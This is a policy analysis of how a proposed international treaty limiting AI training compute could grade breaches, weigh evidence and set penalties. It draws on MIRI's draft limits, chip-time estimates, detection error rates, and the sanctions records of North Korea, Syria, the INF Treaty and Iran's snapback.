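The size of a breach is the easiest thing to measure. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a run of 10²⁵ is a larger breach than one of 1.1 × 10²⁴. But ranking breaches by size alone would put a company's miscounted run above a secret cluster of 1,000 chips that has not trained anything yet, although the cluster is a much stronger sign that a government means to cheat.

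Intent is hard to prove, so a severity scale has to use conduct, above all concealment, as evidence of it. Article IV of the MIRI draft requires a government that discovers a forbidden run on its territory to report and halt it. Doing so is some evidence of good faith, while falsifying a data centre's power records is evidence of bad faith.

A scale must also account for breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to reach the forbidden result after deciding to cheat. The less time remains, the fewer responses can still work. Reversibility matters for a similar reason. Inspectors can remove chips from a warehouse, and a developer can delete a half-trained model, though outsiders would struggle to confirm that it had kept no copy. But once somebody has copied a finished model to several countries, no penalty will undo the breach.

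The strength of the evidence should be assessed separately from the severity of the breach, because it only shows how likely a breach is. If negotiators combined the two in a single score, firm proof that a form was filed late might count for as much as a rumour of a nearly finished ASI. It would be better to use severity to set the harshest response that members may use, and to use the strength of the evidence to determine how close to that limit they may go.

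### The limits in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must hand over its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Above 10²⁴ nobody may train, apart from approved exceptions for things such as medical software and self-driving cars. A lower ceiling of 10²³ covers further training of models that existed before the agreement. Finally, any group of linked chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored site. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that most drafts use as a yardstick.)

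None of these numbers is a known point of danger. Scher and colleagues set the main ceiling slightly below the computation used for the leading models of August 2025, to allow for better algorithms. They chose the lower ceiling for older models because developers had already released many of them to the public. Governments cannot stop people from running these models, but could stop anyone from improving them much. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own one. Such a set would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, even on optimistic assumptions. Scher and colleagues expect this chip limit to be hard to enforce and a lower one to be even harder.

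Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a ceiling on training compute, but the ceilings differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The MIRI draft sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP, another proposal at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. An unapproved run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be presumed to be an attempt to build ASI under the MIRI draft, but would at most need a licence under the other three.

### How older treaties drew the line

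Nuclear inspectors have used a number of this kind for decades. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material that might be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA also estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn each material into bomb parts: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

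A group of technical advisers proposed the first such figures in 1977. They also recommended how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, with what probability, and how many false alarms were tolerable. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, notes that the advisers meant these figures as guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. He thinks the quantities are about eight times too high and the times inconsistent. Inspectors aimed to detect a diversion of plutonium metal within a month, although the state might need only ten days to make it into bomb parts. Even if inspectors detected the diversion immediately, the agency would have hardly any time to report to its board, and the board to the Security Council, before the parts were ready.

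The IAEA's board considers a government's cooperation as well as the quantity of nuclear material when it decides how to respond to a breach. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium and, in the 1980s, separated less than a gram of plutonium. The board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Security Council, because the amounts were tiny and the government was cooperating. It did report Iran, which had hidden a much larger programme for 18 years.

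The Chemical Weapons Convention describes its gravest cases in words rather than numbers. A member that fails to correct a problem can lose rights such as its vote. If a banned activity may do "serious damage to the object and purpose" of the convention, the members can recommend collective measures, and in cases of "particular gravity" they must inform the UN. The convention defines neither phrase. Scher and colleagues cite the serious-damage clause as a precedent for their Article XI, but they left out the requirement of serious damage, so their Council could in theory call for sanctions even over late paperwork.

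The closest precedent for a compute limit may be the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite it for its numerical limit, but its treatment of small breaches is just as useful. Neither country could predict the size of an explosion exactly, so they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations but not count as violations.

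This did not prevent a long dispute. In the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. Many American seismologists disagreed, because the rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves unusually well and made the explosions look larger than they were. Anyone who estimated the size of a training run from a data centre's electricity use could make a similar mistake.

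### How long a forbidden run takes

On paper, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If a developer achieves 40% of that in practice, each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which gives these times:

| Number of chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
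| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Newer chips are faster, and H100s are faster at lower precision. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, all the times in the table would be about 60% shorter.

The MIRI draft gives the accused five days to explain and 24 hours to open the site, so the procedure can take six days even if the Council decides instantly. In six days, 16 chips would complete less than 1% of a forbidden run, and 1,000 chips about a fifth. But 10,000 chips would finish the run two days before the explanation was due. At the faster rate, they would finish in 28 hours, before the 36-hour deadline for acknowledging the complaint.

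Members cannot wait for a training run to start before responding. If the complaint, inspection and first penalty together took 20 days, a hidden cluster of more than about 1,400 chips could finish the run before the penalty began. Secretly owning such a cluster should count as a grave breach, whether or not anybody has used it.

Clusters of this size are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner who actively hides a site could conceal as many as 100,000. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

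A training run can reach the limit without coming near ASI. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁷ FLOP, 10,000 chips would take about eight years to train it and 100,000 chips more than nine months, which might be long enough for sanctions to work. Nobody knows the real figure, and Barnett and Scher say researchers still need to work out how long such projects would take. A low limit gives early warning, but many breaches of it will be harmless in themselves, so governments' first response should be reversible.

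Engineers might also be able to delay a violator's use of a finished model. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe data centres that would encrypt a model leaving them with two keys, one from its owner and one from the state checking compliance. The owner could not use the model elsewhere until that state was satisfied and released its key. This would make the last stage of a breach reversible, but only at sites inspectors already knew about, and only if nobody found another way to extract the model.

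### How often an accusation would be wrong

Suppose one in every 100 suspected sites hides a forbidden cluster. A test, perhaps based on satellite images, flags 90% of the sites that have a cluster and 5% of those that don't. Among 10,000 suspected sites, it would flag 90 of the 100 with a cluster and 495 of the 9,900 without one. Only 90 of the 585 flagged sites, or about 15%, would therefore have a cluster.

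Applying a second, equally accurate test to the flagged sites leaves 81 guilty sites and about 25 innocent ones, so a site flagged by both tests has a 77% chance of being guilty. A third test raises this to 98%. But each test also misses some guilty sites, and after three tests 27 of the original 100 have been missed.

These gains depend on the tests being independent. Satellite images of cooling equipment and records of electricity use both show that a building uses a lot of power, so a cryptocurrency mine might fail both tests. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 such mines in the United States. A chip dealer's sales records or an employee's testimony would add much more, because there is no reason to expect a mine to fail those tests.

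False alarms also become more common as inspectors look for smaller clusters, because many more buildings could contain one. If only one site in 1,000 were in breach, about three in four of the sites that failed two tests would still be compliant.

A refusal to admit inspectors is also evidence of a breach, but it is weaker than it seems, because innocent governments may refuse in order to protect military or commercial secrets. If 10% of innocent governments and 80% of guilty ones would refuse, a refusal at a site that has already failed one test raises the chance of guilt from 15% to 59%.

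How sure a government should be depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a site is guilty, *b* the harm that a response prevents if it is, and *c* the harm that the response does if it is not. The response is worthwhile when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If *b* is 20, an inspection that does 1 unit of harm to an innocent country is worthwhile once *p* passes 5%. The threshold is 50% for an export ban that does 20 units of harm, and 95% for an air strike that does 400. With these invented values, one positive test would justify an inspection, two would justify the export ban, and three would justify the strike.

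Somebody who expects ASI to kill everyone would choose a far higher *b*. If *b* were 10,000, a strike would be worthwhile once the chance of a breach reached 4%. A government could then justify bombing every site that failed a single test, even though 85% of them were innocent. But this calculation ignores the option of waiting. If inspectors can settle the question tomorrow, a strike today prevents only the harm that would happen before then.

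Members would choose very different values for *b*, so the treaty should fix a standard of evidence for each response. The MIRI draft permits force on "credible evidence", which might mean a 15% chance of guilt or a 98% one. The International Court of Justice has required stronger evidence than that phrase suggests. In 1988 an American frigate hit a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. Other mines found nearby had serial numbers that matched those of Iranian mines. In 2003 the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and rejected the American claim of self-defence.

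### A possible scale

The scale below is illustrative and is not taken from any draft treaty. It uses the MIRI draft's limits and the chip speed in the table above. A "sign" means a positive result from one independent test.

| Breach | Time until a forbidden model | Evidence needed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register three weeks late | No sign of one | The missed deadline | Send a reminder, then publish the lapse |
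| Declared run 2% over the limit through a counting error | Already over, with little added danger | The developer's records | Audit the developer; treat a third case in a year as deliberate |
| Undeclared university cluster of 100 chips | 10 months | Sales records or a visit | Require registration within 30 days, or remove the chips |
| Banned AI research on declared chips | Unknown | Chip-use records and interviews | Switch off the chips until auditors are in place |
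| Hidden cluster of 1,000 chips | 29 days | One sign for an inspection, two for a penalty | Inspect within 24 hours; withhold new chips |
| Hidden cluster of 10,000 chips | 3 days | One sign for an inspection, two for a penalty | Inspect within hours; cut off chips and shared computing |
| Forbidden run under way at a hidden site | Hours or days | Three signs, or two and a refused inspection | Impose full sanctions; ask the Security Council to act, if necessary with force |
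| Forbidden model finished and copied | None | Three signs, or a copy of the model | Keep full sanctions; cut off the chips needed to run it |

The response could also depend on the government's conduct. A government that lied to inspectors might face the next harsher response, and one that reported its own breach the next milder one. The MIRI draft's presumption of intent applies equally to an honest 2% overshoot and a secret training run.

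Any such scale is weakest against the fastest breaches, because they leave the least time to collect evidence. Collecting three independent signs might take weeks, while a cluster of 10,000 chips needs three days to finish a training run. Members can reduce this problem by acting firmly against hidden clusters before a run begins, but if they first learn of a cluster during the run, they will have to choose between acting on weak evidence and acting too late.

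### How much doubt governments will accept

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so both sides accepted that inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley recalls that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

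Seismologists could not have settled the matter, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in the Soviet Union each year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one tremor was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. If ten were secret tests, three inspections would have a 50% chance of finding at least one, and seven would have an 81% chance. Seismologists cannot determine whether a 50% risk of exposure is enough to deter a government, or whether the higher chance of detection is worth admitting four more teams that might include spies.

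Daley expects the same argument over AI. Somebody will have to decide how large a hidden run the inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. Opponents of a treaty can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify it. Opponents of the test ban did this with a real technique, in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. They assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it was and how serious the consequences would be for a state that got caught.

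Harack and colleagues note that no agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable, and suggest that states could adjust the number and strictness of checks until they reached the certainty they wanted. But stricter checks would expose more secrets. Daley proposes that experts from both countries test verification methods together before negotiating positions harden, and publish error rates for agreed types of cheating. Governments would still argue about how much risk to accept, but they would be using the same figures.

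### Automatic penalties and deliberate vagueness

An automatic penalty takes effect unless somebody stops it, as with the snapback of sanctions in the Iran nuclear deal. A discretionary penalty requires a decision to impose it, so an accused member of the two-member Council in the MIRI draft could block it. Automatic penalties are also easier to predict and give a violator less opportunity to bargain its way out.

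American law on Pakistan shows a limit of automatic penalties. From 1985 the Pressler Amendment cut off most aid unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush kept certifying this until 1989, even as evidence of a bomb programme mounted, while the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Bush stopped in 1990, after those forces had left. Although the penalty was still automatic, certification had become a political decision. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, nobody could dispute the facts, and the United States imposed sanctions as the law required. But by July Congress had exempted food exports to protect American wheat farmers.

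Automatic penalties are most suitable when the facts are clear and the penalty is easy to reverse. A data centre operator that turned inspectors away could lose its chip licences the same day and get them back when it let them in. But if a single positive test triggered the penalty, 495 innocent sites in the earlier example would be penalised. An automatic air strike would be indefensible, because nobody could reverse it after a false alarm.

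Negotiators must also decide how much of the scale to publish. With public limits, developers know how to comply and governments know when they should act, but violators also learn how far they can safely go. A violator might split a forbidden project among many small clusters, much as a state might divert nuclear material a little at a time, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. The MIRI draft partly deals with this by counting chips that work together over a network as one cluster. A government also loses credibility if it does not enforce a published limit, as the United States found over chemical weapons in Syria.

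A sensible compromise would be to publish the limits, the standards of evidence and a minimum penalty for each breach, but leave the maximum unspecified. A government thinking of cheating would know it would lose at least its chip supply, but could not work out whether cheating was worth the full penalty. Treaty members could not use this ambiguity to hint at unlawful force, because the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use.

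### Why fixed limits would age

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train when the treaty began would take about 10²³ two years later. After a little more than four years it would take less than 10²², and nobody would have to report the run. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. If the draft's restrictions on research doubled the time that each improvement took, the limits would last about eight years, but the agreement might be needed for decades.

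Lowering the limit would keep it relevant but make it harder to enforce. At 10²³ FLOP, 1,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in three days, and 100 chips in a container could finish it in 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten use "enforcement breaking point" for the level at which an enforcement method stops working. They expect chip tracking and the monitoring of known sites to remain fairly effective as limits fall, but not the search for hidden sites. After about two years of unrestricted progress in algorithms, enforcement would therefore depend mainly on whether members had registered nearly all their chips at the start.

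Models also no longer need more training to become more capable. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities by spending more computation on each answer. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that just running existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of ASI much. That judgement is now harder to defend, since by late 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. A government could now use thousands of copies of an existing model to look for better algorithms, on declared chips that were supposedly answering customers' questions. The MIRI draft forbids such research, but a scale based only on training FLOP would not register it. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can substantially automate AI development, governments will have to control how people use them, which requires more invasive monitoring.

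### Limits on capability, and who would revise them

A limit on what models can do would go out of date more slowly than a limit on FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer one, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so inspectors could prove a violation only once the violator had the model. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the campaign group PauseAI would still restrict models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and another proposal would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk. A government accused under either rule could dispute what the rule means until after the training run had finished.

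In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign asked governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that existing national rules largely could not supply the material for such an agreement. The rules seldom covered the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, and five of the nine bodies classed as dedicated AI regulators had no enforcement powers.

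Capability tests may be more useful for revising a compute limit than for replacing it. Under Article XIII of the MIRI draft, the technical staff could test legally trained models and use the results to judge whether the limits were still low enough. If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP proved unexpectedly good at AI research, that would be a reason to lower the limit before anyone trained a larger one.

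Some drafters would have members revise the threshold at a yearly meeting, whereas the European Union lets its AI Office revise the EU's own threshold. Under the MIRI draft, the director-general could make an emergency change lasting 30 days, but either the United States or China could keep an outdated limit in place by refusing to extend that change.

Reversing that default would make the rule harder to block. The ceiling could fall by an agreed factor each year unless both countries voted to keep it unchanged. Developers would know the limits years ahead, and a government that wanted a higher limit would have to convince its rival that the higher limit was safe.

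## What sanctions and referrals have achieved when arms treaties were broken

In January 1961, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, *Foreign Affairs* published "After Detection—What?" by Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Most of the debate over the ban was about whether instruments could detect cheating. Iklé argued that a government that expects inspectors to catch it may still cheat if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent or absorb the response. His RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) had argued that detection deters only governments that expect the consequences to outweigh the gains from cheating.

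Iklé did not expect most responses to pass this test, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* He thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured states would soon want to resume other business with the violator. World opinion would be weak because people forget. He divided military responses into two kinds. In a restorative response, the injured state builds whatever the treaty had stopped it from building. A cheat has little to fear from this, since at worst it ends up where it would have been without a treaty. Iklé put the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response leaves the violator worse off, but the injured country must pay for more weapons and risk an arms race.

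According to Finke, writers on AI agreements envisage enforcing them either through shared digital keys that would let members halt each other's AI development, or through the usual consequences of breaking a treaty, such as sanctions or referral to the Security Council. Nobody has built the keys, so the record of sanctions and referrals since 1961 is the best available evidence of what a violator would face.

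### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but inspections did not begin until 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the plutonium and nuclear waste that North Korea had declared did not match the inspectors' analysis, which suggested that it had more plutonium than it admitted. After North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites, the agency's board found it in breach on 1 April 1993 and reported it to the Security Council. By a United Nations account, the Council only decided "to invite" North Korea to comply, and China and Pakistan still abstained.

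In May 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium it had made. The United States considered bombing the site and began to seek UN sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactors, and in return it was to receive fuel oil and two modern power reactors. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, thought sanctions had been instrumental in persuading North Korea, according to Roberts. The Security Council had not yet imposed any, so the threat of sanctions, together with the offer of oil and reactors, persuaded North Korea to sign.

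The freeze lasted eight years, with inspectors continuously present, and was the best result anyone has achieved with North Korea. On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. Within a month the consortium that supplied the fuel oil decided to stop deliveries. In December North Korea ended the freeze, cut the seals and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it became the first state to announce its withdrawal from the treaty (International Peace Institute, 2010). It then extracted enough plutonium for perhaps half a dozen bombs from about 8,000 fuel rods that had been under seal.

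North Korea had agreed to the freeze in return for fuel oil, so cutting off the oil as a penalty also removed its reason to keep the freeze. Washington had no comfortable alternative, because rewarding a government that is cheating invites more cheating. An AI treaty that would suspend a violator's access to shared computing could face the same problem. Monitoring should not be part of the same bargain, because the violator could then end it in response.

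North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Security Council imposed sanctions. The Council had passed nine sanctions resolutions by 2017, all unanimously, according to PISM's *Sanctions Regime on North Korea Weakens Further* (2024). Early resolutions covered weapons, luxuries, and nuclear and missile goods. Later ones banned exports of coal, seafood and textiles and capped oil imports. North Korea's exports fell by more than 80% in 2018, by South Korean estimates.

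North Korea did all three things Iklé feared. Its artillery within range of Seoul, and later its nuclear weapons, discouraged an attack. It circumvented sanctions by transferring oil between ships at sea and stealing cryptocurrency, including about $1.5 billion in a single 2025 theft that the FBI attributed to it. It absorbed the effects of the sanctions it did not circumvent, under a government that had stayed in power through a famine in the 1990s. In October 2026 its foreign ministry declared that sanctions "may work on the weak but never on us" (Anews, *North Korea says sanctions ‘work on the weak but never on us’*, 2026).

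Sanctions have not stopped North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the country has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. In November 2026 the IAEA's director general told the agency's board that North Korea had expanded an older enrichment plant, according to Zwirko's *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (2026). A week later Kim Jong Un called for more weapons, having just ignored an offer from President Trump to meet, as PBS News reported in *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). Sanctions may have slowed the programme, and North Korea's poverty may have deterred other governments from following its example, but both effects are hard to measure.

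The UN panel that investigated violations of the North Korea sanctions has also ended. Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024, casting the only vote against, while China abstained, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Veto* (2024). States are still legally required to apply the sanctions. Eleven countries set up a replacement team outside the UN, but it does not include China or Russia, through which most of North Korea's trade passes.

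### Syria

On 20 August 2012 President Obama told reporters that moving or using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross "a red line for us". On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The American government counted 1,429 dead, though other estimates were lower. UN inspectors were already in the city to investigate earlier reports of chemical attacks. Within four weeks they confirmed that sarin had been used, but they had no mandate to say who had fired it. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It had broken the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of such weapons but provides for no inspections or penalties.

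Obama prepared to bomb Syria. The British Parliament, remembering the mistaken intelligence about Iraq, voted against taking part, and Obama then asked Congress for approval that he would probably not have got. Roberts had written a decade earlier that many American allies had come to distrust Washington's evidence after it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic weapons in Asia in the 1980s, and after it bombed a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998. Roberts adds that allies also find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it.

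Russia offered an alternative to air strikes, and on 14 September, 24 days after the attack, it agreed with the United States that Syria would join the convention and surrender its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. The deal removed far more than the planned air strikes could have destroyed, though critics say Obama damaged the credibility of American threats by not striking. President Bashar al-Assad apparently took the threat of bombing seriously, and he could meet the demand without losing power.

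Syria's disarmament was incomplete. By April 2014 Syrian forces were dropping chlorine, a common industrial chemical that any member of the convention may own for peaceful purposes. A joint investigation by the UN and the convention's inspectors later blamed the government for several chlorine attacks, and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. The Security Council had resolved in 2013 to impose measures if Syria cheated, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions, and later in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation.

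Within three days of the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it said the aircraft had flown from. Planes were soon using the base again. In April 2018 a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, and a week later the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to chemical weapons. The first strike may have had some effect, since investigators have not blamed the government for another sarin attack on the scale of Khan Shaykhun, but it did not stop the use of chlorine. The effect of the second is harder to judge, because Assad's forces were close to winning the war around Damascus and had less use for gas.

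In April 2021, seven years after the first chlorine attacks, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's right to vote, by 87 votes to 15. The suspension did almost no harm to a government at war. Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

### Russia and the missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the United States, Russia concealed its violation by using two kinds of test that were each lawful on their own. It first fired its 9M729 cruise missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Only someone who knew that both tests used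 the same missile could detect the violation.

American officials dated the first tests to 2008 but did not raise them with Russia until 2013 or publicly accuse it of a violation until July 2014. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of breaches of its own. No inspector could settle the argument, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

The United States had few penalties left to threaten, since it was already imposing sanctions on Russia over Crimea. In December 2017 it restricted exports to two Russian companies involved with the missile and began research on a missile of its own. The NATO allies jointly endorsed the accusation only in December 2018, after Russia had deployed the missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and 16 days later tested a missile of a type the treaty had banned.

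This was the restorative response that Iklé had described, and it had the weakness he predicted. Russia kept its new missile and could now build others openly. It has since fired the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, at Ukraine, most recently in May 2026, according to SIPRI. The American withdrawal was only partly a penalty, because many in Washington wanted missiles to match those of China, which had never been a party to the treaty. That makes the precedent worse for an AI treaty, since a government that already wants to resume development could use a rival's breach to justify doing so.

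### Iran before the attacks

An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, partly because Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate a suspension of enrichment. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December. By then Iran had installed a few hundred centrifuges, and by 2013, after several more rounds of sanctions, it had about 19,000.

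The measures that hurt Iran most came from outside the Security Council. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by about half, and its currency lost more than half its value. In 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get sanctions lifted. In July 2015 his government signed a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

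Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,000, kept no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and admitted inspectors to its whole supply chain. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The Security Council had demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, but the deal let it continue under limits. Sanctions brought Iran to an agreement once the other side made a demand that Iran's leaders could accept.

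In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions, although inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. The new sanctions put Iran under at least as much economic pressure as in 2012 and cut its oil exports even more than the earlier ones had, but this time Iran expanded its programme. It had little reason to trust an American promise to lift the sanctions. From July 2019 it exceeded successive limits, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. By the time Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026).

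### How snapback reversed the veto

The deal's negotiators had expected that Iran might cheat and that Russia or China would then veto new sanctions. Their answer was snapback, the automatic return of suspended sanctions. Just Security describes the procedure in Resolution 2231, which worked as follows:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Security Council of "significant nonperformance" by another.
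2. If no member has proposed a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution within 30 days of the notice, all the old sanctions return.

Permanent members of the UN Security Council can normally use their veto to block sanctions. Under snapback, the Council instead had to pass a resolution to continue sanctions relief, so the United States, Britain or France could restore the sanctions by vetoing it, and Russia and China could not stop them.

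The United States first tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran through the nuclear deal's "snapback" procedure in August 2020. Nearly all the other members of the Security Council replied that it was no longer a participant, having left the deal two years earlier, and the Council took no action. Britain, France and Germany had a better claim because they were still in the deal, but they waited until 28 August 2025, six years after Iran began to exceed the limits and shortly before the power expired in October. Snapback would restore every UN sanction at once and probably end what remained of the deal, so they were reluctant to use it for anything less than a complete breakdown. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by letting sanctions return in stages.

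Once they had acted, the procedure worked. The Jewish Virtual Library records that a resolution to continue the relief got only four votes on 19 September, so nobody needed to veto it. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay. *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (Nichols, 2025) reports that the sanctions returned on 28 September, including an arms embargo, a ban on enrichment, asset freezes and permission for other states to seize forbidden cargo.

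Iran objected that the Europeans had no right to trigger snapback because they had in effect abandoned the deal themselves, as IntelliNews reported in *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. Iran also moved to suspend an arrangement with the IAEA on renewed inspections. Russia and China argue that the UN sanctions expired permanently in October 2025.

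Russia and China could not veto the return of UN sanctions on Iran under snapback, but they could keep the UN from monitoring them. In September 2026, a week after the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council again, they vetoed an extension of the expert panel meant to do the monitoring. The panel had never started work because the two countries had rejected all eight proposed candidates, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The Council's committee on Iran also had no chair and could do nothing. Negotiators who copied snapback into an AI treaty would need to appoint the monitors in advance, guarantee their budget and state that the penalties have no expiry date. Otherwise, a violator's friends could use any of these decisions to block enforcement.

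### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, third edition, 2007). It scores each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning state achieved its goal and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, and counts the case as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. Sanctions succeeded in 70 of 204 cases between 1914 and 2000, or 34%. The rate was 51% when the goal was a modest change of policy, such as the release of a prisoner, but 31% when the goal was to weaken the target's military power.

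Robert Pape, a political scientist, re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he counted a case as a success only if the target conceded most of what was demanded, the concession came after the sanctions, and nothing else explained it better. He found that force had decided 18 of the 40. In another eight the target had not conceded, six were trade disputes rather than attempts to change a political decision, and three were unclear. That left five successes, or about 4% of the 115 cases.

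Hufbauer and his colleagues asked whether sanctions helped, perhaps alongside military pressure, while Pape asked whether they could replace it. Pape's figure is therefore more relevant to a treaty that rules out force, and Hufbauer's higher figure to one that keeps force in reserve. The cases are hard to classify. Libya, for example, gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003 after years of sanctions, but also after the invasion of Iraq and the interception of a shipment of centrifuge parts.

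Both counts have a selection problem, because a threat that succeeds is never carried out. Suppose that 40 governments want a forbidden weapon. The threat of sanctions stops 30 of them, and sanctions later persuade one of the other ten to give up. A researcher who studied only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 10%, although threats and sanctions together had stopped 31 of the 40. This effect appears to be real. Daniel Drezner, in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), found that most of the American disputes he studied over trade, labour and the environment ended at the stage of threats, with larger concessions than when the United States imposed sanctions.

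Newer datasets are larger and partly correct for this. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats. The Global Sanctions Data Base has more than 1,300 cases since 1950, but its success ratings rely heavily on official statements, and governments seldom announce that their sanctions have failed. Even a complete list of threats would leave out governments that never considered cheating because they knew they would be punished.

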